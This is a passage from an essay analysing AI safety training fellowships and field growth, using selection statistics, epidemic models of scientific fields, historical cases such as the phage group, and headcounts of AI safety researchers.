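Both estimates could be too high or too low. Someone who had never published on AI, or never planned to work on it, might have taken it up a year later anyway after reading a book. But BlueDot's count of 20 leaves out anyone who had wanted to enter the field for years and would never have managed it alone. Many physicists and mathematicians who consider alignment are probably in that position, so the 6% may exclude the people for whom a course makes the most difference.

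These figures do not apply to MATS or Astra. Early programmes admit many people who are only curious, and most of them do something else afterwards. The selective fellowships mostly take people who have already decided to work on alignment. This raises the placement rate but probably lowers the share of placements that the fellowship caused.

ARENA selects applicants mainly for technical aptitude and how likely they are to pursue AI safety. The second criterion favours people who need the least persuading, which is a problem for recruiting from other fields. Suppose that a committed machine learning student has a 90% chance of entering the field without the course and 95% with it, while an undecided neuroscientist has a 10% chance without it and 40% with it. A programme that wants a high placement rate should choose the student, but one that wants to change careers should choose the neuroscientist,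 whose chance rises by 30 percentage points instead of 5, even though the neuroscientist will probably end up doing something else. ARENA has a good reason for its criterion, since graduates could also use what they learn to make AI more capable.

### How well programmes predict performance

A researcher could estimate what a fellowship adds by comparing fellows with similar applicants who were rejected. Such applicants are more likely to exist when programmes cannot distinguish precisely between candidates.

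MATS (2026) examined five cohorts of its applicants to improve its selection process. In several of these cohorts, mentors had rated fellows on their skill in the subject, how well they carried out research, their knowledge of AI safety, and their commitment to its aims. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that MATS could have predicted 8% of the variation in these ratings from the applications in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the third.

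Even these figures are too high, because a model with several inputs will fit some of the variation by chance. The model for the first cohort used about five inputs for 57 fellows. Five random inputs would explain 5/56, or 9%, of the variation on average, so the 8% is no better than chance. The models for the other two cohorts used about nine inputs each, and the usual correction for the number of inputs reduces the 34% to about 23% and the 26% to about 12%.

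The coding test was worse at predicting mentors' ratings. According to MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, a randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher test score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70–78% of the time. Among those who got in, however, the correlation between test scores and mentors' ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in the three cohorts. The analysis recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

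It would be a mistake to conclude that applications contain almost no information. Mentors rated only people who had been good enough to get in, and a score always predicts less within a narrow group than across everyone who applied. If *r* is the correlation between score and performance among all applicants, and the scores of those admitted are only *u* times as spread out, the correlation among those admitted is

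*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If *r* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.4, the correlation among the fellows is about 0.22. A score that explains 25% of the variation among all applicants would explain only 5% among the fellows.

The analysis supports the more modest claim that applications can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but MATS describes ranking within the top fifth as largely guesswork. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found a more extreme result among students in programmes that combine a medical degree with a doctorate. None of the information from their applications predicted how they performed or how much research they later did, even when the study compared the top fifth of students with the bottom fifth.

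Mentors' ratings are a rough measure. The four ratings mostly rise and fall together, as if mentors formed one overall impression of a fellow. According to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, mentors' ratings, coding scores and placements have all consistently improved as the acceptance rate has fallen, but MATS's own analysis found average ratings of 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 in four successive cohorts, with no clear improvement. Mentors may now expect more. In any case, a rising placement rate at MATS could be entirely due to stricter selection.

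Publications are a more objective outcome, and applications predict them better. In MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, a model using application data ranked a fellow who later published above one who did not 72–78% of the time. However, the samples were small, and the model was tested on the same people it had been fitted to. In the two most recent cohorts, an applicant's earlier publication record was the best predictor. Because people who have published before tend to publish again, a fellowship's alumni could publish many papers even if the fellowship taught them nothing.

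### Comparing the last accepted with the first rejected

Selection near the cut-off is largely guesswork, which is unfair to individual applicants but useful for measuring a fellowship's effect. If a selection score explains 25% of the variation in performance, an applicant who scores two standard deviations above another will perform better about 79% of the time. When the gap is a fifth of a standard deviation, this falls to 53%. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are therefore nearly alike, except that those above it got the fellowship. If many more of them work in AI safety 18 months later, the fellowship is the likely reason.

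Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and often use it to study grants and scholarships. It needs no lottery, and mentors do not have to accept anyone they did not choose. Programmes already hold the application scores, and researchers can usually find applicants' current jobs and publications in public sources. The main obstacle is consent, because applicants gave their details for a different purpose.

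Comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff can show whether a program changes careers only if the cutoff decides who gets in. At MATS, the obvious cutoff is the combined score needed to reach the final stage, and it doesn't decide this. In summer 2026, about 600 applicants on the experimental track reached that stage because of their combined score, but mentors ranked hardly anyone from the bottom tenths of that group. Applicants just above the cutoff therefore had almost as little chance of a fellowship as those just below it, so comparing them would find no effect however good MATS is.

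Mentors' own rankings allow a better comparison. A mentor with two places who ranks three people leaves one close runner-up, and the 2026 round produced 63 people whom a mentor had ranked but who received no offer at first. Suppose a researcher compares 60 of them with the 60 lowest-ranked people who got in. If 80% of the fellows and 60% of the runners-up later work in AI safety, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about 4 to 36 points. If 70% of the runners-up do, the interval runs from −5 to 25 points, and the researcher cannot tell whether the programme helped. Five cohorts of that size would narrow the interval for this 10-point difference to between 3 and 17 points. Most other fellowships are much smaller and would have to pool their data.

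Some runners-up will apply again, and others will go to Astra or LASR Labs instead. If every runner-up at MATS found an equally good fellowship elsewhere, the comparison would show no effect of MATS, even if fellowships as a whole changed many careers. It would help a funder decide whether to add places at MATS, but not whether to fund fellowships at all.

It would also provide little evidence about the strongest fellows, who are well above the cut-off. If a few exceptional people account for most of what a cohort achieves, an average taken near the cut-off leaves out most of the value. But exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the effect on their careers may be smaller than their achievements suggest. Marius Hobbhahn is certain that Apollo would not exist without MATS. The founders of Timaeus thought something like their research agenda would probably have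 appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

No AI safety training programme has published a comparison of this kind, or any other comparison with rejected applicants. Coefficient Giving has reportedly studied MATS in detail but has not released the results. ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps, plans to follow up with the applicants it rejects from its next cohort. Its cohorts are small, so the result is unlikely to be precise.

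## How fast research fields grow

Even if a fellowship changed every participant's career, alignment could still grow slowly, because newcomers need supervisors, good problems and eventually jobs. Other fields have started small and become large by recruiting from neighbouring fields, and a few are documented well enough to show how long this took.

### Science as a whole

Derek de Solla Price, who pioneered the measurement of science in the 1950s and 1960s, argued that science grows exponentially, meaning that the bigger it is, the more it adds each year. But he expected this growth to slow as science approached some maximum size, because people and money are limited. A graph of its size over time would then follow a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S.

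Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, tested both ideas on publications from four databases, one of which goes back to the seventeenth century. If a quantity grows by a share *g* every year, its doubling time in years is

ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

They estimate an overall growth rate of 4.10% a year, which means a doubling every 17.3 years. A single rate fits the data rather badly, though, and they found four main periods with different growth rates.

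| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| Since 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

An exponential curve fitted the growth of all publications combined better than a logistic curve did, so there is no sign yet of the ceiling that Price expected.

These rates measure growth in everything published so far, not in the number of working scientists, but the two are probably similar. Bornmann and colleagues cite Fanelli and Larivière's study of more than 40,000 scientists, which found that individual output has not risen once co-authorship is taken into account. If each scientist publishes no more than before, most of the growth must come from an increase in the number of scientists.

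At 5.08% a year, the rate for all of science, a field of 600 people would have about 985 after ten years. At 21%, the rate that the 2025 survey of AI safety fitted to the number of technical researchers in the field, it would have about 4,000. A new field can grow that fast because it takes people from older ones, which science as a whole cannot do. The rate for all of science is therefore a sensible guess for alignment's growth once the field is mature, but a poor guide to the next ten years.

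### A topic that spreads like an infection

*Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) describes this early phase with a four-group model borrowed from epidemiology. People take up a topic after contact with someone who already works on it, much as they catch a disease, except that they need a period of training before they can pass it on.

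| Group | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|
| *S*, susceptible | People who could take up the topic but haven't yet |
| *E*, exposed | People who are learning it but haven't published on it |
| *I*, infected | People who publish on it and can teach it |
| *R*, recovered | People who have stopped working on it |

If *N* is the total number of people in all four groups, the yearly changes are:

- change in *S* = Λ*N* − β*SI*/*N*
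- change in *E* = β*SI*/*N* − κ*E* − ρ*EI*/*N*
- change in *I* = κ*E* + ρ*EI*/*N* − γ*I*
- change in *R* = γ*I*

Λ (lambda) is the rate at which new people, such as graduate students, enter the pool of possible recruits. β (beta) is the number of newcomers an active researcher would start on the topic each year if everyone around them were still a possible recruit. The average apprenticeship lasts 1/κ years and the average researcher stays active for 1/γ years. ρ (rho) allows for trainees who learn faster because they meet several active researchers.

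Over a whole career, each researcher brings in *R*₀ = β/γ newcomers, as long as there are plenty of people left to recruit. The topic spreads if this is more than 1. The length of the apprenticeship does not appear in the formula, so longer training delays recruits without reducing their eventual number. It does affect how fast the field grows. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, and if ρ is zero, the field grows at a steady rate *r* that satisfies

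(*r* + κ)(*r* + γ) = βκ.

Suppose each researcher trains for four years (κ = 0.25), then stays active for ten years (γ = 0.1) and recruits one newcomer every two years (β = 0.5). The formula gives *r* = 0.186, or growth of about 20% a year. The next table changes one of these invented numbers at a time.

| Assumption | *R*₀ | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year apprenticeship, as above | 5 | 20% | 3.7 years |
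| Each researcher starts a fifth more newcomers | 6 | 25% | 3.2 years |
| Researchers stay for 20 years instead of ten | 10 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| Apprenticeship takes one year | 5 | 33% | 2.4 years |

A summer school mainly raises β, because it puts many susceptible people in a room with active researchers. It also raises Λ if it reaches students who had never thought about the subject. A bootcamp shortens the apprenticeship, and lasting positions keep people active for longer. All three speed up the field's growth, which is one reason to doubt that funders must choose between training and jobs.

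Shorter training looks like the best option in the table, but only if people who trained for one year can teach as well as people who trained for four. If they each start half as many newcomers, growth falls to 13%, which is lower than with four years of training. Growth is the same under both if they start about two thirds as many. Rushing recruits can therefore slow a field's growth, apart from any effect on the quality of their research.

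Long training also gives people time to drop out. *The power of a good idea* (Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, 2005) presents an earlier version of the model in which trainees can leave before they finish. With a four-year apprenticeship, losing a tenth of trainees each year cuts *R*₀ from 5 to 3.6 and growth from 20% to 16%. With a one-year apprenticeship, the same dropout rate cuts *R*₀ only to 4.5.

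The 2008 study fitted the model to the number of authors in six fields. The table shows what the fits imply.

| Field | Apprenticeship | Time active | *R*₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 5.0 years | 4.8 years | 64 |
| Cosmic strings | 4.0 years | 7 months | 2.6 |
| Prions and scrapie | 4.5 years | 2.7 years | 1.9 |
| Bird flu (H5N1) | 1.4 years | 1.7 years | 2.4 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 2.0 years | 10 years | 9.7 |
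| Quantum computing | 2.4 years | 10 months | 3.2 |

The apprenticeships were about as long as a doctorate or a postdoctoral job, which is reassuring. Bird flu research, which became urgent after the first human cases in 1997, had the shortest apprenticeships. In most of the fields, contact between trainees and several active researchers (ρ) made no difference, though Bettencourt and colleagues suspect that the model may not capture this kind of contact well. If the result is right, it would weaken the case for programmes that house their fellows together.

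I would be wrong to read too much into any single figure.

Each fit has nine adjustable numbers, including the starting size of every group, and many combinations of them will reproduce a smooth rising curve. The model also predicted that quantum computing would begin to level off within five to ten years, but the field went on to attract far more people and money. For alignment, the most serious omission is employment, because everyone who finishes training in the model becomes an active researcher, whether or not there is a job for them.

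The six fields also offer some evidence on whether extra people get in each other's way, as Nate Soares of MIRI fears they do in alignment. When the number of new authors in a year doubled, the number of new papers rose 2.6-fold in quantum computing (from the mid-1990s) but only 1.7-fold in prion research. Papers per new author therefore rose with size in some fields, including the two theoretical ones, cosmic strings and inflation, and fell in others. These figures count against the idea that extra people get in each other's way in every field, though papers are a poor measure of progress and Soares's complaint is about people with different visions rather than output.

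### Who catches a new idea

The 2005 study tracked the spread of Feynman diagrams, a method of organising long calculations in particle physics, in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Its data are unusually good because its co-author, the historian David Kaiser, had traced the early users person by person. In each country, more than 80% of these users were graduate students or postdocs when they began using the diagrams. Bettencourt and colleagues write that older physicists "simply did not re-tool".

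If alignment spreads the way Feynman diagrams did, it will recruit mostly young people and have to wait for them to become senior. That is a problem for employers in AI safety, who mostly want senior people. However, Feynman diagrams were a technique, and experienced physicists could do good work without them. Senior researchers usually move into alignment because of the problem it addresses, and they may be able to keep their old techniques.

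The 2005 model also includes sceptics, who recruit from the same pool as adopters. Robert Oppenheimer held up Freeman Dyson's promotion of the diagrams at Princeton for several weeks, until Hans Bethe intervened. In Moscow, Lev Landau refused to have them discussed in his seminar and told an interested student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions. The diagrams spread more slowly in the Soviet Union, partly because of this opposition and partly because physicists there were isolated from the West. In the model, an idea cannot take hold where sceptics already make up a large enough share of the population. By this reasoning, winning over one influential professor may do more for recruitment than another workshop, because the professor's students then become available.

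### How physicists entered biology

Max Delbrück, a theoretical physicist by training, went to Copenhagen in 1931 on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship. Niels Bohr was asking there whether living things, like light, might need two descriptions that are both valid but cannot be used together. Delbrück found the suggestion "intriguing and annoying" (Hayes, 1993, *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*) and decided to learn some biology. He took a job in Berlin as assistant to the physicist Lise Meitner because her institute was near a biology institute. There he organised private discussions between physicists and biologists, and in 1935 he published a paper with two of them on what kind of molecule a gene might be.

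The Nazi authorities did not consider him politically mature enough for a university career. In 1937 the Rockefeller Foundation offered him a second fellowship, this time in biology, which he hadn't applied for. The foundation was then funding a good deal of biology that used the methods of physics and chemistry, and its director of natural sciences, Warren Weaver, named the new field "molecular biology" in 1938.

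Delbrück went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to study the genetics of fruit flies, but found the specialists' jargon too hard to learn in a reasonable time. After missing a seminar on bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, he went to see the speaker, Emory Ellis, to find out what it had covered. Phages suited a physicist far better than fruit flies did. A single phage could infect a bacterium and produce a hundred or more copies in about half an hour. The equipment was simple, and the results were clear spots on a layer of bacteria that anyone could count.

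By the end of 1943 Delbrück had two close allies, Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey. Until 1944 most researchers worked on phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so they could hardly compare results. Delbrück negotiated the "phage treaty", under which everyone agreed to concentrate on the same seven phages and one strain of bacteria. Using the same organisms let the researchers build on one another's experiments without having to agree on a theory. Alignment lacks something like this if Soares is right that its researchers' efforts do not combine.

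In 1945 Delbrück ran the first phage course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. Applicants had to pass a mathematics test. The course ran every year for 26 years and taught well over 400 people, including the physicist Leo Szilard. Hayes reports that of about 130 people who took one of the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. That is 23%, or about three people a year.

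The 23% is a placement rate, like the 75% that MATS reports, and some of those people would surely have entered the field anyway. Hayes concludes only that the course must at least have confirmed their interest. The numbers still show how small an influential field can be. Eight people came to the first phage meeting in 1947. Six years later, 272 scientists attended a symposium on viruses at Cold Spring Harbor (Cobb 2013). The symposium had a much wider subject, so the increase, equivalent to 80% a year, is not a measure of how fast phage research grew.

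Several things besides the course drew physicists into biology. Erwin Schrödinger's short book *What Is Life?* made Delbrück's ideas about the gene famous in the mid-1940s and suggested that living matter might reveal new laws of physics. The war had also just ended, and some of the physicists who moved into molecular biology were veterans of the Manhattan Project, according to *The Roots of Bioinformatics*. Up to 1953, recruits to phage research came in about equal numbers from the physical and the biological sciences. The course could not have brought in so many physicists if few had been ready to change fields.

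Many of these recruits came looking for new laws of physics. Nobody found any, but the recruits still helped to establish molecular biology, and Delbrück, Luria and Hershey shared a Nobel Prize in 1969 for their part in it. This is mildly encouraging for a young field that may also have misunderstood its central problem. It helped that phage researchers could learn from an experiment within a day or so that they were wrong, which is true of some alignment research but not of the parts that concern future systems.

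In this case, people came shortly before positions. Delbrück spent nine years in the United States before he got a chair in biology. In 1946, a year after the first summer course, Cold Spring Harbor, Caltech, Illinois and Manchester all offered him senior posts, and Vanderbilt University, his employer, promised him everything he wanted if he stayed. Hayes describes how Delbrück's laboratory at Caltech then became the centre of the field, and how visitors from Paris, Copenhagen and Geneva came to work there and took the methods home. Permanent laboratories like this one gave people recruited through the summer course a place to work. Maloy's *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics* traces the course's successors, which have continued since Delbrück's death and trained generations of biologists.

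### Fields that foundations helped to build

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) studied the early growth of several fields for Open Philanthropy, which was then deciding how to support research on the risks of advanced AI. His main conclusion is that funders have tried most of the obvious methods for growing a field, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these often work.

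Muehlhauser studied bioethics most closely. New treatments such as heart transplants raised ethical questions in the 1960s that most American doctors did not want to spend time on, so theologians and philosophers took them up. Foundations paid for the first two large centres. One of them, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years of its creation in 1971. In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of medical schools did by 1984. Muehlhauser estimates all this took $10–20 million of early funding. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without the money, but also that the funders were lucky, because government commissions and courts soon needed experts and bioethicists were the only ones available.

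Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, grew largely because of one organiser, Henry Manne. He ran several-week economics courses for law professors, and other courses for judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. None of these people had to change jobs, so this is a good precedent for bringing alignment to researchers in established fields. Discoveries were also easy to make. One later dean recalled getting tenure, in effect, for pointing out that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Easy problems attracted people quickly, as John Wentworth complains they do in alignment, but the ones in law and economics were also worth solving.

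Cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom with tiny machines) hardly grew. Advocates of both sought publicity before they had done much technical work, and dismissed the scientists in the nearest fields, low-temperature biologists and chemists respectively, who then worked to keep them out. By one cryonicist's account, biologists threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser is very unsure how much this hostility mattered, since both fields may have failed because their central claims were doubtful. Alignment also reached the public early through popular books and blogs, and some of its researchers still ignore the academic literature. But it now has hundreds of papers a year at leading conferences, which neither cryonics nor molecular nanotechnology came close to.

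Muehlhauser's way of choosing these cases favored fields that succeeded. He began with lists of philanthropic successes and other well-known examples, then chose fields that resembled AI risk research as he saw it in 2016 and had good written histories. People seldom write the history of a field that never grew. Suppose that funders try the obvious methods in 100 young fields and 20 of them flourish. If historians write about 18 of the 20 successes and only 2 of the 80 failures, the methods will seem to work 90% of the time instead of 20%. Including cryonics and nanotechnology, which failed, reduces the bias a little, but both are famous and most failed fields are obscure. The phage group and the six fields in the epidemic model are subject to the same bias.

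The cases still show that a few determined organisers with a modest amount of money can sometimes build a field in ten or fifteen years. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to follow everything a foundation funded in, say, 1970.

### What happens when growth stops

Fast growth can leave a field with too many trainees, because people who enter during a boom may finish their training after it has ended. The US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1998 and 2003, from under $14 billion to about $27 billion, a growth rate of 15% a year. Universities built laboratories and took on more students and postdocs, who did much of the research. After 2003 the budget barely kept up with inflation, then fell behind it. Many more people were applying for grants, and the success rate fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006.

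A simple formula explains why a boom hides the problem. Suppose the number of permanent posts grows by a share *g* each year, a share *e* of the people in them leave, and each of those people trains *t* newcomers a year on average. The share of newcomers who can get a permanent post is

(*g* + *e*)/*t*.

If each permanent researcher trains one person every four years, *t* is 0.25. If 3% of permanent researchers leave each year and the number of posts grows by 15%, 72% of trainees can find a permanent post. If growth falls to zero, only 12% can, even though the rate of training hasn't changed. Each researcher trains about eight people over a 33-year career, but a field of constant size needs only one of them as a replacement.

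AI safety is growing quickly, but it already has several fellows for every opening. With a tenth of technical staff leaving each year, if growth slowed from 21% to 5%, openings would fall from 186 a year to 90, and about twice as many fellows would compete for each one. Most of the field's money comes from a few donors and AI companies, so a slowdown could be sudden.

Fellowship programmes can respond to the job market faster than doctoral programmes can. A fellow who starts in January is looking for a job by the summer, so programmes can see a shortage of jobs developing and admit fewer people. A university that doubled its doctoral intake in 2000 could not undo that decision if there were too few jobs when those students graduated six years later. The shorter delay only helps if fellowship programmes watch for shortages, and most have so far been trying to grow.

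### Counting the people in AI safety

The best-known headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. It estimates roughly 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and about 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, using an intuitive guess for each organisation. McAleese's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100, respectively.

He gives the growth of technical FTEs as 21% a year, a doubling time of 3.6 years. But going from 300 to 600 in three years is growth of 26% a year. The rates differ because the 26% compares two counts he made three years apart, while the 21% comes from a curve he fitted to the years 2010 to 2025, for which he had to work out how large the field used to be.

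To estimate the field's size in earlier years, McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. For example, he counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from its founding in 2010, when it had few employees of any kind. His estimate for the whole field in 2015 was about 50 people. A reader who had been in the field then thought the number was at most 30, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Overestimating the field's early size makes its growth look slower than it was.

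Readers can use his published list to repeat the calculation for different starting years. For each year, the table adds up the 2025 sizes of all technical organisations that existed in that year and compares the total with the 604 FTEs active in 2025.

| Starting year | Technical FTEs, by this method | Growth per year to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 50 | 18% |
| 2015 | 56 | 27% |
| 2020 | 154 | 31% |
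| 2022 | 386 | 16% |

The growth rate can be anywhere from 16% to 31%, depending on the starting point. The last row is probably the least reliable, because it measures only growth from new organisations and leaves out everyone Anthropic, DeepMind or METR hired after 2022.

For his 2022 estimate, McAleese instead assumed that each organisation starts with one person and adds the same number every year. Applied to the 2025 list, that assumption gives about 160 people in 2022 and growth of 56% a year since then. That growth rate is surely too high, because it assumes that 14 organisations that opened in 2022 each started with one person. The true rate must be between 16% and 56%. The 26% from the two separate counts is a reasonable central guess, and is close to Ryan Kidd's estimate of 25%.

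Even the 26% annual growth rate is accurate only if the two counts missed a similar share of people. If both missed half, the field is twice as large as counted but has grown at the same rate. If the counts included 60% of technical researchers in 2022 and 50% in 2025, the real numbers were 500 and 1,200, and growth was 34% a year.

McAleese's survey probably misses many researchers. It counts 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader thought DeepMind's team alone had more than 40, and another was surprised at how small the figures were. McAleese counted teams that work on safety full-time, and accepts that including staff who do so occasionally could add a lot. Safety's share of papers at the main machine learning conferences rose about sixfold between 2022 and 2025, while the survey's headcount doubled, so the number of university researchers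 it overlooks has probably grown faster than the staff of dedicated organisations. If so, the annual growth rate of 26% is too low for the field as a whole.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years keep going up, and inferred that the current total is too low by 50–100%. The inference is weak, because much of the revision comes from the new assumption about past sizes, which doesn't affect the 2025 figure.

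The non-technical count is harder to interpret. Growth from 100 to 500 people in three years would be 71% a year, but the survey's estimate is about 30%. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 people in its table, so either they have nearly tripled in size or the earlier count missed most of their staff. The table also includes some people who work on other things. It lists 25 people at one Cambridge centre, where a researcher thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant to the risks of very advanced AI.

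Counting papers instead of people still requires defining the field. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found that research activity had increased significantly since 2015, five years before McAleese's headcount starts rising quickly. But they searched for fairness, privacy and explainability as well as value alignment, and the journal with the most technical papers in their results was *Expert Systems with Applications*, which few people in the dedicated field are likely to have read.

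### Whether capability research is growing faster

A reader of McAleese's survey compared it with a chart of capability researchers and judged that the number of capability researchers was growing by 30–40% a year. This is one person's reading of one chart, but if it is right, the change in the ratio of capability to safety researchers depends heavily on how fast safety is growing. If capabilities grows by 35% a year and safety by 21%, the number of capability researchers per safety researcher doubles in a little over six years. If safety grows by 26%, doubling takes ten years. At 34%, the rate if the survey is missing a growing share of safety researchers, the ratio hardly changes.

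The absolute numbers may matter more than the ratio. McAleese suggested that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem, and gave the example of the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers. His figures are rough because he got them from ChatGPT. If technical AI safety had 600 people in 2025, it would reach 3,000 in about eight and a half years growing at 21% a year, or in seven years at 26%. If it already had 1,200 and grew by 34% a year, it would take just over three years.

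Only the last of these is fast enough for people who expect AI to surpass the best human researchers before 2030. They have reason to care less about the growth rate than about who is already in the field and how much of its work AI agents can do. For people who expect to have twenty years, even 21% growth is fast, and the harder task will be finding enough good supervisors to sustain it.
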